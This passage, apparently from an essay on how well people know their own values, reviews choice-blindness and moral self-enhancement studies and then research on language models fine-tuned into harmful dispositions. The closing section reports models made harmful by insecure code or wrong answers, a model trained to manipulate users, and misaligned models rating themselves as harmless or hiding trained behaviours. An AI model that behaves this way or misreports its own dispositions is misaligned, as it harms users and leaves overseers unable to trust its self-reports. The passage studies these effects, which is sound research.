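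Many of these people had expressed strong opinions. The reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points. Even when the original rating was 1 or 9, they missed 31% of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals. Politically active people were more likely to notice a reversal at once when the statement was about a topical issue than when it was about a principle.

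The main objection is that participants may have trusted what was on the survey form. People sometimes misread questions and hardly ever expect a survey's wording to change, so it is often sensible to trust a written answer over a vague memory. A person who did so could still argue well for the reversed view, because she had heard the arguments from other people. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by telling participants that there was no time limit and that they wouldn't judge anyone's opinions. They also report that people who had missed a reversal seemed genuinely surprised when they learned about the trick. This makes it less likely that participants noticed but were too polite to object, though it doesn't show that they were wrong to trust what seemed to be their own answers.

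Another response is that an opinion isn't real if its owner doesn't notice when someone reverses it. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to accept this, because it would mean that about half of the Swedish population has no real opinions on the most prominent moral issues of the day. People may also retain some trace of their original view. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Argentine participants were less confident about reversed answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the reversal.

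The trick can also change what people think. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that people who accepted a false record of their political views moved towards it, and that the shift was still present a week later. The effect was larger among people who had given arguments for the false answer. This change is drift, because the researchers altered the record without regard to which view was right. People wouldn't remember it as a change either, because they think they held the new view all along.

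A small mistake about her present values would matter much less for Ruth than a reversal. Suppose the weight she reports giving animals typically differs by 0.1 from the weight she really gives them, and this difference is unrelated to her other errors. If her real weight is typically wrong by 0.2, her reported weight is typically wrong by √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22. If she instead mistook a weight of 0.2 for 0.8, a difference of 0.6, the same calculation would give about 0.63.

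### Inflated ratings of one's own morality

A person may know what she values and still be wrong about how well she lives up to it. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked people recruited online to rate how desirable each of 30 traits was, and to rate themselves and the average person on each trait from 1 to 7. On average, participants rated their own honesty at 5.9 and the average person's at 4.4.

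Some difference between the two ratings is reasonable, because people know less about strangers than about themselves, and a careful person will therefore rate strangers closer to the middle of the scale. To separate this caution from unjustified self-praise, Tappin and McKay first measured how typical people's self-ratings were. For moral traits, each extra point in a person's self-rating went with an extra 0.85 points in the average self-rating of the whole sample. A person's moral self-ratings are therefore a good guide to how other people rate themselves.

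Tappin and McKay then looked at how ratings rose with a trait's desirability. For each extra point of desirability, people rated themselves 0.76 points higher on a moral trait, but rated the average person only 0.21 points higher. If participants had used their self-image properly to judge others, a slope of 0.21 for the average person would have matched a slope of 0.21/0.85, or 0.25, for themselves. Tappin and McKay call the difference between 0.76 and 0.25, about 0.5, irrational. Of the 270 people in this analysis, 90% inflated their moral traits in this sense, compared with 81% for traits to do with competence and drive and 50% for sociability.

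Tappin and McKay compared self-ratings with other people's self-ratings, not with anyone's behaviour. If everyone exaggerates their honesty, the average self-rating is exaggerated too. Alternatively, people may be right about themselves and too harsh about others, an interpretation that KUNC's *Do You Suffer From Illusions of Moral Superiority* (2017) sets out for general readers. It may be safer to underestimate a stranger's honesty than to trust a cheat. The 1.5-point gap on honesty could therefore be entirely self-flattery, entirely unfairness to others, or a mixture of both.

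The study also doesn't measure error in anyone's evaluative beliefs. A woman might be as honest as she thinks, but give honesty too much weight compared with kindness. The study is more useful as a warning to someone who thinks her moral judgement is better than her neighbours'. Nearly everyone in the sample had a more flattering view of their own character than of other people's, so feeling morally better than others is weak evidence of being better.

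### Language models with altered dispositions

Researchers can train a disposition into a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and then check whether the model describes it correctly. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, but never described the behaviour in the training data. The models could often describe it when asked about themselves.

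Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues reproduced this with other models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). After a little training, a risk-taking model described itself correctly in all its test answers, and a model that wrote insecure code described itself correctly in 85%. Models that had learned to manipulate someone into saying a particular word were correct in 56% or 66% of their answers, depending on the word.

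Bozoukov and colleagues produced nearly the same answers by adding one fixed vector, or list of numbers, to a model's internal activity. A model may therefore describe itself correctly without examining itself, if whatever pushes it towards risky gambles also pushes it towards the word "risk". The model describes its present disposition and the researchers compare this with how it was before, so it doesn't have to notice a change.

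Recognizing that one's values have changed for the worse takes more than noticing that they have changed. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which also made the models more harmful when they answered unrelated questions. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the worst of ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil.

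| Latest training | Measured harmfulness (0–1) | Self-rating (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Models that behaved more harmfully generally gave themselves worse ratings, but the ratings were a poor guide to the amount of harm. The models trained on wrong trivia answers were slightly more harmful than those trained on insecure code, yet rated themselves less than half as harmful. A bad self-rating also didn't mean that a model regarded its new disposition as a mistake. When offered a choice between harmful and harmless behaviour, the trivia models picked the harmful option about 92% of the time.

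Other altered models describe themselves as harmless. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a different model on six kinds of bad material. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice said in at least 96% of trials that they resembled a harmful AI system more than a well-behaved one. The versions trained on insecure code or bad legal or security advice chose the well-behaved system every time. Yet for 65% to 97% of the test questions, depending on the version, at least one in ten of their answers was harmful. Training had raised these three versions' self-ratings for harm from 0.04 to between 0.28 and 0.41, but not enough to change which system they chose.

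Weckauff and colleagues also asked the models to predict how harmful a judge would find their answers. All of them guessed too high for harmless answers and too low for harmful ones, and seeing the answer first helped only a little. Any poor forecaster whose guesses stay near the middle would show the same pattern, so the models may not be biased about themselves in particular.

A correct self-description may also contain nothing specific to the model that gives it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour in nine sets of tests. The average correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Asking them about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Asking about the model itself mainly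 made the answers more flattering. Training a model on its own record improved some predictions but also changed its behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it used to behave. The earlier *Looking Inward* (2024), however, found that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that they adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that predicting a single answer may be easier than knowing how often one behaves in a certain way across many situations.

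Training can strengthen a disposition while making it harder for the model to report. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, while its score for listing those constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. It did better on another kind of question about itself, so it still had some access to what it had learned.

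Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, obtained better descriptions by adding a small trained component to the altered model. With it, the model revealed its hidden behaviour in all seven cases tested. An earlier method missed some of these behaviours and consistently produced descriptions of wrong ones instead. The new method still produced some false descriptions, though about half as many as the earlier one. It also requires the data used to alter the model, and Ruth has no comparable record of everything that shaped her values.
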